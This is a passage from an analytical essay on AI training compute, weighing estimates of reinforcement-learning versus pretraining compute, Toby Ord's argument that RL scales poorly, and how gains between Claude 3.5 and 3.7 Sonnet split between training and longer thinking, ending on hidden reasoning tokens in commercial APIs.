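The uncertainty is much larger for o1 and o3. Epoch AI thinks their RL stages were smaller than the largest training runs of the time, which exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but probably not by many orders of magnitude, since two of the models in the table had reached 10²³. The range therefore spans a factor of about 1,000. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, but this narrows the range only a little because Epoch AI could not tell whether the amounts referred to any actual model.

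Figures for RL compute differ even for DeepSeek, the most open of the leading developers. R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, went straight from pretraining to RL. Khatri and colleagues, citing DeepSeek's own paper, report that its RL run took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining compute. That is about a fifth of the share that Epoch AI estimated for R1. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because they concern different models and one counts chip time while the other counts operations. The difference still matters for forecasts, because RL could grow 27-fold before matching pretraining compute if it starts at 3.75%, but only about fivefold on Epoch AI's figures.

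It is also unclear what "reasoning training" should include. Nemotron scored about as well as R1 and o1 with a much smaller RL stage relative to its pretraining, but Nvidia had first trained it on reasoning that R1 produced. Microsoft similarly trained Phi-4-reasoning on output from o3-mini. Some of the benefit of RL on one model therefore reached another as ordinary training text. A good reasoning model looks very cheap to train if only Nemotron's own RL is counted, but not if a share of R1's is added. Epoch AI notes that the direct cost also leaves out the experiments needed to choose tasks and rewards, which could cost far more than the final run. A reported tenfold rise in RL compute between two generations is only informative if the developer included the same things in both figures.

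### Better models from less compute

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but performed better. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a shift towards post-training. Until then, most developers had spent about a hundred times as much on pretraining as on post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who used to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

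OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggests that it did not because RL on a larger model takes longer, needs more experiments and requires suitable tasks that OpenAI did not yet have, while OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. Epoch AI inferred this from outside the company, but the pretraining losses that OpenAI published a year later fit it well, since they show GPT-4.5 as a temporary improvement that the next models did not match.

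On the public ECI, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6. If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 used less total training compute, an increase in that total can't explain the gain. RL compute, tasks, method and longer thinking all remain possible explanations. GPT-5 was not necessarily cheaper to develop, either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so some of what looks like a better method may have come from using more compute for experiments.

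Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the year's Claude models with under 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes RL. The RL stage of these models must therefore also have used under 10²⁶ operations, which is one of the few firm upper limits on a leading company's RL compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a similar statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who added that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms and not just more compute.

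In the discussion under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov compared the statement with an earlier guess that the initial pretraining of the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov had based the guess on assumptions about the number of chips, the numerical precision, the ratio of training text to model size and the profit margin on each token sold. Anthropic did not name the models below the limit, but Nesov thinks they probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8. If they do, the guess was at least three times too high and at least one of the assumptions was wrong. The limit does not show which one, and Nesov revised several at once. Nesov also considers the statement compatible with a larger figure for Mythos and Fable, so Anthropic's strongest models may be exceptions.

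### What a wrong compute figure does to a slope

Researchers usually estimate what compute contributes by plotting scores against the logarithm of compute and measuring the slope in points per tenfold increase. Suppose one model scores 140 and its successor 150, and outsiders estimate their training compute at 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The slope is then 10 points per tenfold increase. If the successor really used 10²⁶ operations, compute grew only 3.3-fold, about half a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, and the true slope is about 19.

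Overestimating the growth in compute also leads to underestimating the contribution of better methods and data. Suppose controlled experiments had shown that a tenfold increase in compute adds 6 points when nothing else changes. By the outsiders' estimates, compute would account for 6 of the 10 points, leaving 4 for better methods and data. By the true figures, compute would account for about 3, leaving about 7.

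Overestimating compute by the same factor for both models doesn't change the slope, because the ratio between them stays the same. But the factors may well differ. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, outsiders who infer compute from prices or performance will overestimate it more for Claude than for GPT. They will also overestimate it more for recent Claude models than for older ones if Anthropic's efficiency has been improving.

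Random errors in the compute estimates also bias a regression over many models, even when they average out to zero. They multiply the expected slope by V / (V + E), where V is the variance of the true log compute and E is the variance of the errors in log compute. If the models typically differ from their average by a factor of three, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three, V equals E and the expected slope is half the true one.

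A bigger problem is deciding whether to plot scores against RL compute or total compute. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, o3 scored 6.5 points above o1 with ten times the RL compute. If both models used the same pretraining compute and o1's RL stage amounted to 1% of it, total compute rose by only 9%, and the slope against total compute would be an implausible 175 points per tenfold increase. If o1's RL stage was instead 20% of pretraining, as Epoch AI estimates for R1, the slope would be about 16 points. None of these numbers isolates the effect of compute, because the tasks, the method and the length of thinking could all have changed between o1 and o3.

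### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord tried to estimate how much RL compute improves performance, starting with two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. One shows the model's AIME score rising with RL compute, and the other shows it rising with the compute the model uses to think about each answer. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord reads both as logarithmic scales that cover a factor of about 100. Over that range, more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the climb from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. The chart from the o3 livestream shows a similar trend, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increases by a factor of 10,000.

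If a tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking tokens, it should help about as much as using three times as many thinking tokens (roughly the square root of ten). Ord checked this against OpenAI's later releases. o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which was trained with ten times as much RL compute as o1. o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on tests of software repair and graduate-level science.

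Ord then expressed the result in terms of GPT generations. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each generation used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Earlier research had found that such an increase improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more thinking. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking to produce the same gain, so matching a GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. Developers could afford large increases while RL was a tiny share of their costs. But in July 2025 xAI presented a chart showing that Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. From that level, another tenfold increase in RL makes total training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord concluded that developers would not be able to scale RL cheaply for much longer, and that further gains from compute would have to come mainly from longer thinking.

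Critics objected that charts comparing different releases don't separate the effects of changes to the base model, post-training and test settings. Before accepting any general law, they wanted comparisons at fixed token budgets and experiments that remove one change at a time over several generations. The objection is sound, but correcting for these changes would not necessarily make RL look better. Suppose a better base model supplied half of o3's advantage over o1, measured on a logarithmic scale. Ten times as much RL would then have helped only as much as 1.7 times as much thinking, so RL would scale even worse than Ord claims. The comparison with GPT-5 is even weaker evidence, because Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and inferred another tenfold increase from the same pattern the comparison was meant to confirm.

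The curves from within a training run are better evidence because the base model stays the same, but they come from one company and one benchmark. The conversion into GPT generations is the least reliable part of the argument, since Ord in effect squares an uncertain number. If 100 times as much pretraining were worth 300 times as much thinking rather than 1,000 times, the equivalent increase in RL would be 90,000-fold instead of a millionfold.

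One critic argued that extra thinking stops helping an older model at some level, and that RL raises this level, so GPT-4 would not match GPT-5 however long it thought. Ord replied that this was largely his own point, since most of the benefit of RL comes from making much longer reasoning productive, and the developer must then pay for that reasoning.

Ord conceded more about why RL scales poorly. He had written in the essay that RL extracts less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining. Another critic observed that a constant disadvantage shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without making it flatter. Ord agreed and suggested that the growing length of answers might explain the slope. In DeepSeek's training of R1, answers lengthened steadily from 500 to about 9,000 tokens, so total compute grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.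 A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times the steps, which halves the slope. The critic guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, while Ord had estimated three times as many. For a gain the size of a GPT generation, the critic's guess would mean 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute instead of a million times as much.

### Curves with the base model and tasks held fixed

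A controlled experiment can measure these slopes without the confounds. Khatri and colleagues used RL to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 of the 53,000 for testing. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each held-back problem 16 times, and they recorded the average pass rate. More compute meant more passes over the same training problems, so the tasks did not change with the budget. In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. From three repeats of a shorter run, they estimated an error of about 0.02 in the fitted ceiling on the pass rate.

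The ceiling depended heavily on the method. Computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, which extra compute alone could not have done under the old method. Larger batches of problems and longer reasoning also raised it, though progress was slower at first. Other changes mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. Some methods that looked better with a small amount of compute fell behind when given more.

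The base model also mattered. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. An outsider who saw only the final scores and assumed the base models were equal would have overestimated the larger model's RL compute by at least a factor of six.

Even here, the gain from one change depended on the rest of the training recipe, which developers know and outsiders usually don't. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a single recipe, then removed them one at a time and retrained. Returning to the lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although raising it had given a large gain in the simpler recipe.

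Given these results, the o1 and o3 charts cannot show how RL will scale in general, because the slope of a score against RL compute depends on the combination of base model, tasks and method. Scores could rise above Ord's line with a better recipe, and would fall below it with a recipe that has a low ceiling. However, Khatri and colleagues focused on new problems of the same kind as the training tasks, and most of their experiments were in mathematics, so their curves are weaker evidence of how RL compute affects a broad index such as the ECI.

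Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the curves on a wider range of tasks. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems, and in a second run added 5,000 programming problems. They fitted the S-shaped curve of Khatri and colleagues and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling, to the first 200 steps. Both fitted almost perfectly (R² above 0.99 on average). They then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

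A curve that fits well over a limited range therefore cannot show whether scores will eventually level off, and the same is true of the straight lines on OpenAI's charts. Changing less than a tenth of the training problems also changed which curve gave the better forecast. Predictions were reliable on mathematics but not on programming or planning. Cheng and colleagues list several other groups that studied RL scaling in 2026, including Meta, which reported that the training scores of its Muse Spark model rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps.

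### Training tasks that resemble the test

RL raises scores most reliably on problems like those it trains on. Suppose half the questions in a benchmark resemble the training tasks and half do not, and the old model solves 40% of each. If RL raises the score on the familiar half to 80% and does not change the other half, the benchmark score rises from 40% to 60%. A test with only unfamiliar questions would show no gain. Training tasks can resemble a benchmark even if the developer did not train on its questions, because competition problems and programming exercises are popular as benchmarks and, since their answers are easy to check, are also natural training material.

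Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics RL improved mathematics scores in both Qwen and Google's Gemma, but on many other benchmarks the two models' scores moved in opposite directions after training on the same problems. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on all other benchmarks. How widely a model improves therefore depends on the base model as well as the training tasks, and a higher mathematics score is poor evidence that a new generation has improved in general.

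The researchers sorted Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy. On average, 16 attempts at a question used 3.24 different strategies before RL and 2.66 after. For one programming question, the base model's attempts were spread over three strategies, but after RL all 16 used binary search. RL seems to have made some approaches much more likely at the expense of others. Scores rise where the favoured approach works, even outside the training domain, but can fall where a problem needs one of the neglected approaches. Still, 12.7% of the attempts after RL used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, though some of these strategies may have been too rare to appear in a sample of 16.

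Overlap between training text and a test can also hide a gain. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) compared models that reason at length with close counterparts that do not, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, using the same token budget for both. They did about equally well on MATH-500, an older benchmark, but the reasoning models were ahead on AIME 2024 and further ahead on AIME 2025. This may be because older problems and their solutions are more likely to appear in the pretraining text, where a model without long reasoning can learn them too. Reasoning could also help more on the newer tests because they are harder, but human contestants did better on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one. If overlap is the reason, a comparison on MATH-500 alone would hide most of the gain from reasoning training.

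The same researchers also used puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust, such as by adding disks or checkers. Models without long reasoning did as well or better on easy versions, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed completely on the hardest. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) disputes the last result, arguing that some puzzles had no solution and that the scoring counted limits on output length as failures of reasoning. This criticism does not affect the mathematics comparison. The results on the easy and medium puzzles still suggest that the measured benefit of reasoning training depends on a test's difficulty as well as its overlap with the training data.

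Later experiments make the mathematics result look less general. Cheng and colleagues gave models equal numbers of attempts, not equal numbers of tokens, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. RL most often raised the success rate for a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On AIME 2025, that share moved in opposite directions for Qwen and Gemma after the same mathematics training. On BoxNet, a planning task the base model rarely solved, RL raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

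## Splitting a gain between training and longer thinking

RL training raises a model's scores partly by improving its reasoning within a given number of tokens, and partly by teaching it to use many more tokens productively. Two analyses from 2025 tried to separate these effects in the gain from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), using the same test results. One found a roughly even split between training and longer thinking, while the other attributed 63% to 92% of the gain to longer thinking, depending on the benchmark.

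The pair is unusually suitable because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without long reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) describes it as both an ordinary language model and a reasoning model. It answers straight away in standard mode and reasons first in extended thinking mode, where a programmer can limit the thinking to any number of tokens up to 128,000. Both modes use the same weights, so training cannot explain a difference between their scores.

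Comparing the older model with the standard mode requires assuming, as both analyses do, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the older model plus reasoning training. Anthropic calls the standard mode an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". The figures Kaplan released in December 2026 also fit the assumption, since the two models have almost the same pretraining loss (the October release is listed there under its informal name, Claude 3.6 Sonnet). But the upgrade could also have included mid-training or other changes that do not show up in the pretraining loss.

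### Compute-equivalent gain

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI asked how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain and find it in three steps.

They start with a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve to their benchmark scores and pretraining compute. In its simplest form the curve is

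s = σ(a + b log₁₀ C),

where s is the score, C the compute, and b the steepness. They then run the curve backwards. Given the reasoning model's score, they find the compute C* at which the curve reaches that score:

log₁₀ C* = (ln(s / (1 − s)) − a) / b.

Finally, they divide C* by C₀, the compute that went into the ordinary model. The ratio C*/C₀ is the compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose an ordinary model trained with 10²⁵ operations scores 50%, and its reasoning counterpart scores 73%. If b is 1, the curve reaches 73% at 10²⁶ operations, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10, even though the reasoning model did not use ten times the compute. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models they studied most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts.

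On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, they found a gain of roughly 9x for o1 over GPT-4o. They repeated the calculation on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME. Across the three tests, early reasoning models had gains on the order of 10x. From Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x.

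The range is wide because the method depends heavily on the curve, and there are few models to fit it to. Ho and Berg could not fit a good curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, and they had no compute estimates for Gemini. DeepSeek's V3 was also trained partly on the output of an early version of R1, so it was not a clean example of a model without reasoning training.

Progress in pretraining methods also distorts the curve. Later models in a family have more compute and better methods, so the curve rises faster than it would from compute alone. If half of the curve's steepness in the example above came from better methods, b would be 0.5 with the methods held fixed. Reaching 73% would then take 100 times the compute, so the gain would be 100x instead of 10x. Ho and Berg acknowledge that their method could underestimate the gain for this reason.

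Other errors can push the estimate up. If outsiders overestimate how fast compute grew within a family, the curve looks too flat and the gain too large. If GPT-4o already scored higher than the curve predicts for its compute, the calculation includes that lead in o1's gain. The 10x figure is therefore good evidence of a large improvement on these tests, but not of its exact size.

To split the Claude gain, Ho and Berg calculated it once for the standard mode and once for each of three versions with extended thinking. Dividing the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it gives the part due to thinking. The two parts were about equal. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain means roughly 3.2x from training and 3.2x from thinking.

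This split is more robust than the 10x figure. Both parts are differences in log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), divided by the same b. If the curve passes close to the older model's score, b cancels when you express one part as a share of the total, so a curve that is too steep or too flat would change the size of the gain but not how it divides. The bigger problem is how thinking is defined in the split.

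### A trend line through the token budgets

Ho and Berg count two to three times as many tokens from Claude 3.7 Sonnet as from Claude 3.5 Sonnet even in standard mode, and extended thinking multiplies its output by another 10 to 20. They mention this as a source of uncertainty but do not correct for it, so the half of the gain they attribute to training includes the benefit of longer answers.

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), used the token counts to make the correction. For each benchmark, Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score at its different thinking settings against the average number of output tokens, on a logarithmic axis. The points lay close to a straight line,

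score = p + q log₁₀ n,

where n is the number of tokens and q the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in length. The older model's score fell slightly below the line.

The line gives an estimate of how Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score if it wrote only as much as the older model. Ord calls the difference between that estimate and the older model's score the RL boost. The rest of the gain, from that estimate up to the best score with extended thinking, comes from the extra length.

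| Benchmark | RL boost (points) | Longer thinking (points) | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the model needed up to 30 times as many tokens to get the full gain. Anthropic charged the same price per token for both models, so the answers also cost up to 30 times as much. By contrast, Ord puts the extra cost of training such early reasoning models at about 1%. This split is more useful than Ho and Berg's for working out who pays for the improvement and when, because it counts every extra token as thinking, whichever mode produced it.

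The RL boost is less certain than it looks in the table, because nobody ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the older model's length. The newer model's shortest answers, in the standard mode, were still two to three times as long, so Ord had to extend the line beyond the data. On MATH the line rises by about 19 points for every tenfold increase in length. If the true curve were flatter at the short end, so that halving the length of a standard answer lowered the score by 3 points instead of nearly 6, the RL boost would be about 9 points instead of 6.

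The line cannot be straight everywhere, since scores must stay between 0% and 100%. Ord acknowledges that a straight line exaggerates the result on Mock AIME, where the older model's score is close to zero, and suggests an S-shaped curve there. Ord says length still contributes substantially more than the RL boost whichever S-shaped curve one fits.

### Why the two analyses disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the longer answers in the standard mode, and Ord's published numbers allow a rough check. Suppose the standard mode lies on Ord's line and its answers are two to three times as long as the older model's. The extra length would then add 6 to 9 points on MATH. If those points count as training, as they do in Ho and Berg's analysis, training contributes 12 to 15 of the 34 points, or 34% to 44%, instead of 18%.

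The same adjustment raises training's share on Mock AIME from 8% to between 27% and 37%, and on GPQA Diamond from 37% to between half and two thirds. Averaged over the three tests, the split is then close to even. So the two analyses largely agree about what happened, but differ in whether they count a model's writing more without being asked to as longer thinking or as better training.

The longer answers could be credited to training, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet learned to write them there and users of the standard mode get them by default. They could also be credited to longer thinking, because the extra text often contains reasoning and users pay for it by the token. The boundary is also loose in Anthropic's own tests. On two benchmarks for AI agents, the company gave the model a "planning" tool for writing down its thoughts, separate from the extended thinking mode. One was SWE-bench Verified,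 a test of software repair, so the model could still reason in writing when it was scored there without extended thinking.

The split also depends on the scale. Ord divides percentage points, whereas compute-equivalent gain divides log-odds, which give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. If the older model had scored 5% on Mock AIME, the gains of 4 and 45 points would raise the score to 9% and then 54%. Length would account for 92% of the gain in points but 80% in log-odds, because going from 5% to 9% nearly doubles the number of problems solved.

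Near the top of the scale, the effect reverses. Suppose training raises a score from 50% to 80%, and longer thinking raises it to 95%. Longer thinking contributes a third of the gain in points but just over half in log-odds. Points show how many more questions the model gets right, while log-odds more closely reflect how much pretraining would have had the same effect. Neither scale is the correct one, so a statement such as "82% of the gain came from longer thinking" is incomplete unless it names the scale.

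### The order of the changes

Even if everyone agreed on the scale and on what counts as thinking, the split could still depend on the order in which the training and the extra length are added. Both analyses add the training first. The opposite order can give a completely different answer, as in these invented scores.

| | Short thinking | Long thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 40 | 45 |
| After RL | 46 | 74 |

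The total gain is 34 points, from 40 to 74. If RL comes first, it raises the score from 40 to 46 and length then raises it to 74, so length accounts for 28 of the 34 points, or 82%. If length comes first, it raises the score from 40 to 45 and RL adds the remaining 29 points, so length accounts for 5 points, or 15%.

The answers differ because RL and longer thinking work much better together than apart. In this example, RL alone adds 6 points and longer thinking alone adds 5. The other 23 appear only when the model has both, so there is no fact about which of the two produced them. Longer thinking adds little alone because a model without RL tends to ramble or repeat itself, and RL adds little alone because the model can't use most of what it learned without thinking longer.

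One can still split the gain by convention. The Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over the two orders, gives RL 17.5 points and length 16.5. This nearly even split follows from the averaging rule and is not evidence that RL and length matter equally.

It is more useful to choose the comparison that fits the question. In the invented example, a company that limits Claude 3.7 Sonnet to short answers to cut costs should expect to lose 28 points, which is the loss Ord's method estimates. A company deciding whether RL training was worthwhile should compare the finished model with one that had no RL but is allowed to think for as long, and would find a 29-point benefit. The 6-point RL boost is the right figure only for someone who would have kept the answers short anyway.

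Ord does not claim otherwise. The essay says that RL "opens up" length, and its conclusion is about the costs that developers then have to pay at every use. The method cannot support reading the 82% to mean that RL hardly mattered.

Neither analysis has Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 30 times its usual length, which would settle the order for the real models. That score would depend on how the older model used the extra tokens. Telling it to keep writing might add very little. Letting it make 30 separate attempts and choosing the best could add much more, at least where a checker can recognise a correct answer. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues described earlier suggest that this matters, since models without RL often caught up in mathematics when given enough attempts. The invented score of 45 could therefore be much too low for one way of using the extra tokens and about right for another.

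### How far the result extends to other tasks

The three benchmarks all consist of mathematics or science questions with definite answers, on which long reasoning helps most. Ho and Berg also compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on the other tests that Epoch AI had collected. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks, and more than 5 percentage points better on most of the others. They gained hardly anything on GeoBench, where the task is to identify where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing, so on such tasks there is almost no gain to divide between training and longer thinking.

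Ho and Berg suggest that developers find it harder to train models on tasks without a clear right answer, and that weak image understanding may limit results on GeoBench. They are not confident in either explanation. Reasoning models did better on VPCT, which also uses images, and several beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers.

The choice of benchmarks could also understate the effect of training. Anthropic reported optimising Claude 3.7 Sonnet somewhat less for competition problems in mathematics and computer science, and more for business tasks. If RL mainly improved the model's work on business software, three tests of mathematics and science would not capture much of the RL boost. Ord's method could measure the boost on software tasks, but it would need scores and token counts for both models in the same harness.

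### Two successive reasoning models

The Sonnet pair shows what happened when a developer moved from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. For later generations, one would like to compare two reasoning models in the same way, with one trend line for each. In the notation used earlier, with harness and test conditions held fixed, the gain splits into

f(B₁, R₁, T₁) − f(B₁, R₁, T₀), the effect of length, and

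f(B₁, R₁, T₀) − f(B₀, R₀, T₀), everything else.

If the new model's thinking length is adjustable, an outsider can measure the effect of longer thinking by comparing the model's scores at two lengths. Both scores come from the same weights, so the comparison doesn't depend on how the developer trained them. The rest of the gain is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of RL and any improvements to the base model. Ord attributed this remainder to RL for the Sonnet models by assuming they shared a base. If the base had also improved, the gain from that improvement would be wrongly attributed to RL.

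Ord calls comparing successive reasoning models the more important next step, but warns that public releases include gains from sources other than RL, which inflate the apparent RL boost. An outsider's estimate of what RL contributed at a fixed length is therefore best read as an upper limit, provided none of the other changes made the model worse.

Ord later made such comparisons anyway. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he finds that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, which is the horizontal distance between two trend lines. The gap can also be expressed in points. Ord observes that a hundredfold increase in thinking often raises a score from 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. On a benchmark with that slope, a factor of three in tokens corresponds to about 14 points when both models use the same number of tokens. Those 14 points are an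 upper limit on the RL boost between o1 and o3, and would include any benefit from building o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o.

The order of the changes may matter less between two reasoning models, since the older one can already use long thinking. If the two trend lines are parallel, the newer model leads by the same number of points at every length, and both orders give the same split. Ord notes that the leaderboard of ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, suggests the slope usually stays the same from model to model.

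Results on METR's tasks are less consistent. Only o1-preview was clearly worse than its successors at every budget. The curves of the other OpenAI models crossed, so each was cheaper than another for tasks of some lengths and more expensive for others. Ord wrote in a February 2026 EA Forum discussion that he had expected a model with more RL to do better than its predecessor at every budget.

When the models' curves of score against thinking length cross, the sign of the RL boost can depend on whether training or length is counted first. Suppose an old model scores 50 with 1,000 tokens and 60 with 10,000, while a new model scores 45 and 65 at those lengths. The old model normally uses 1,000 tokens and the new one 10,000, so their published scores are 50 and 65. If training is counted first, it lowers the score by 5 points and length then adds 20. If length is counted first, it adds 10 points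 and training then adds 5.

The crossings on METR's tasks may be partly an artefact of how the curves were produced. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Ord that METR's curves show what happens when an agent is cut off early. An agent working to a large budget may leave an essential step until near the end and so fail if it is stopped halfway, although it could have worked faster if it had been told the limit. Ord accepted the point. A fair comparison would require telling each model its budget in advance and finding the best result it could achieve within that budget.

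When a new model thinks less than the old one, it is clearer to report each factor's contribution in points than as a percentage of the gain. In one of the possibilities mentioned earlier, training added seven points to GPT-6 Astra's score and shorter thinking removed three. Training would then account for 175% of the four-point gain and shorter thinking for minus 75%.

### Longer thinking and larger tasks

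Token use can also rise because models take on larger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026), a post on the Redwood Research blog, argues that this should not count as a gain from longer thinking. It proposes measuring the cost of a model's work as a fraction of what a human would charge for the same task.

For example, suppose a human costs $100 an hour and an old model can do one-hour tasks for $3. A new model can do four-hour tasks for $12. The cost per task has quadrupled, but it is still 3% of the human cost because the task would also take a human four times as long. If the new model instead needed $12 for a one-hour task that the old one could not solve, the cost would have risen to 12% of the human cost. Greenblatt would attribute only this second kind of gain to longer thinking. A developer can repeat it only a few times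 before the model costs as much as the human, whereas gains at a constant fraction of the human cost can continue.

This does not undermine Ord's result for the Sonnet models. Both models answered the same mathematics and science questions, so the human cost stayed the same while token use rose by a factor of up to 30. But on tests where progress means completing longer tasks, such as METR's time horizon, a comparison at equal token counts can be meaningless. Greenblatt points out that a model could in principle answer a mathematics problem in a single token, but it cannot write a program in fewer tokens than the program contains.

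Suppose a task requires 20,000 tokens of code and the old model usually stops after 5,000. The new model fails when limited to 5,000 tokens, so the whole gain appears to come from length. But the old model also fails when given 20,000 tokens, so the whole gain appears to come from training. For such tasks, it makes more sense to hold the cost fixed as a fraction of the human cost and measure how much longer the tasks that the new model can complete are.

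Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came at a roughly constant fraction of human cost, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The curves in the post used made-up data to illustrate this idea and were not evidence for it. Ord agreed that only some growth in token use is harmless, but doubted that Greenblatt had found quite the right way to identify it. Ord noted that even when a new model is better at every budget, its most efficient operating point can be more expensive per hour of human work than its predecessor's.

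A reader's comment under Redwood Research's post suggested testing whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than their time horizon. A later, more detailed analysis of METR's data looked at the tasks that each model completed near the limit of its ability. It found that the models typically cost around 3% as much as humans on these tasks, with no upward trend from one frontier model to the next. Capping spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost hardly slowed the growth of the time horizon, which still doubled about every three months.

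Ord had reached the opposite conclusion, finding moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising rapidly. He divided the largest budget allowed for any task by the time horizon, which can greatly overstate the cost of a typical task. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method requires a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon in that range. The limit has to be high enough for the model to finish much longer tasks, because successes on those also raise the time horizon. The newer analysis is more convincing on this point, but it mostly counts successful attempts, which tend to be the cheap ones, and the models ran in different harnesses.

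It also measures thinking in dollars, so a price cut like the one for o3 in June 2025 makes every task cheaper with no change in the model. The fraction of human cost could therefore stay constant while the model thinks more, if falling prices offset the extra thinking. Token counts for the same tasks would avoid this problem, if the tokens a developer reports fairly measure how much its model thinks.

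## Hidden reasoning and what token counts leave out

For the leading commercial models, only the developer can supply that count. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers the answer and, on request, a summary of the reasoning, but not the reasoning itself. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun et al., 2025) reproduces a usage record from OpenAI's o4-mini for a word problem about a ship's speed. The customer was billed for 2,950 tokens, of which 326 were the visible answer and 2,624 were hidden reasoning.

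### What customers can see

OpenAI does not return its models' raw reasoning to programmers, but they can request a summary. Each response also includes the number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI bills as output. Google does much the same for Gemini. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning either. A separate model writes the summaries, and responses from recent Claude models include them only on request. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning whether or not the customer requests a summary.

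The companies explain little about why they hide the text. Anthropic mentions "preventing misuse", and its newest models may refuse to repeat their reasoning in an answer. Under a related rule, OpenAI discards saved reasoning when a customer moves a conversation to a different family of models, and it cites distillation (training another model on a model's output) as the reason. Google gives no reason in its guide. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the full text would help competitors train similar models and attackers get around safety measures, and that it could leak private information.

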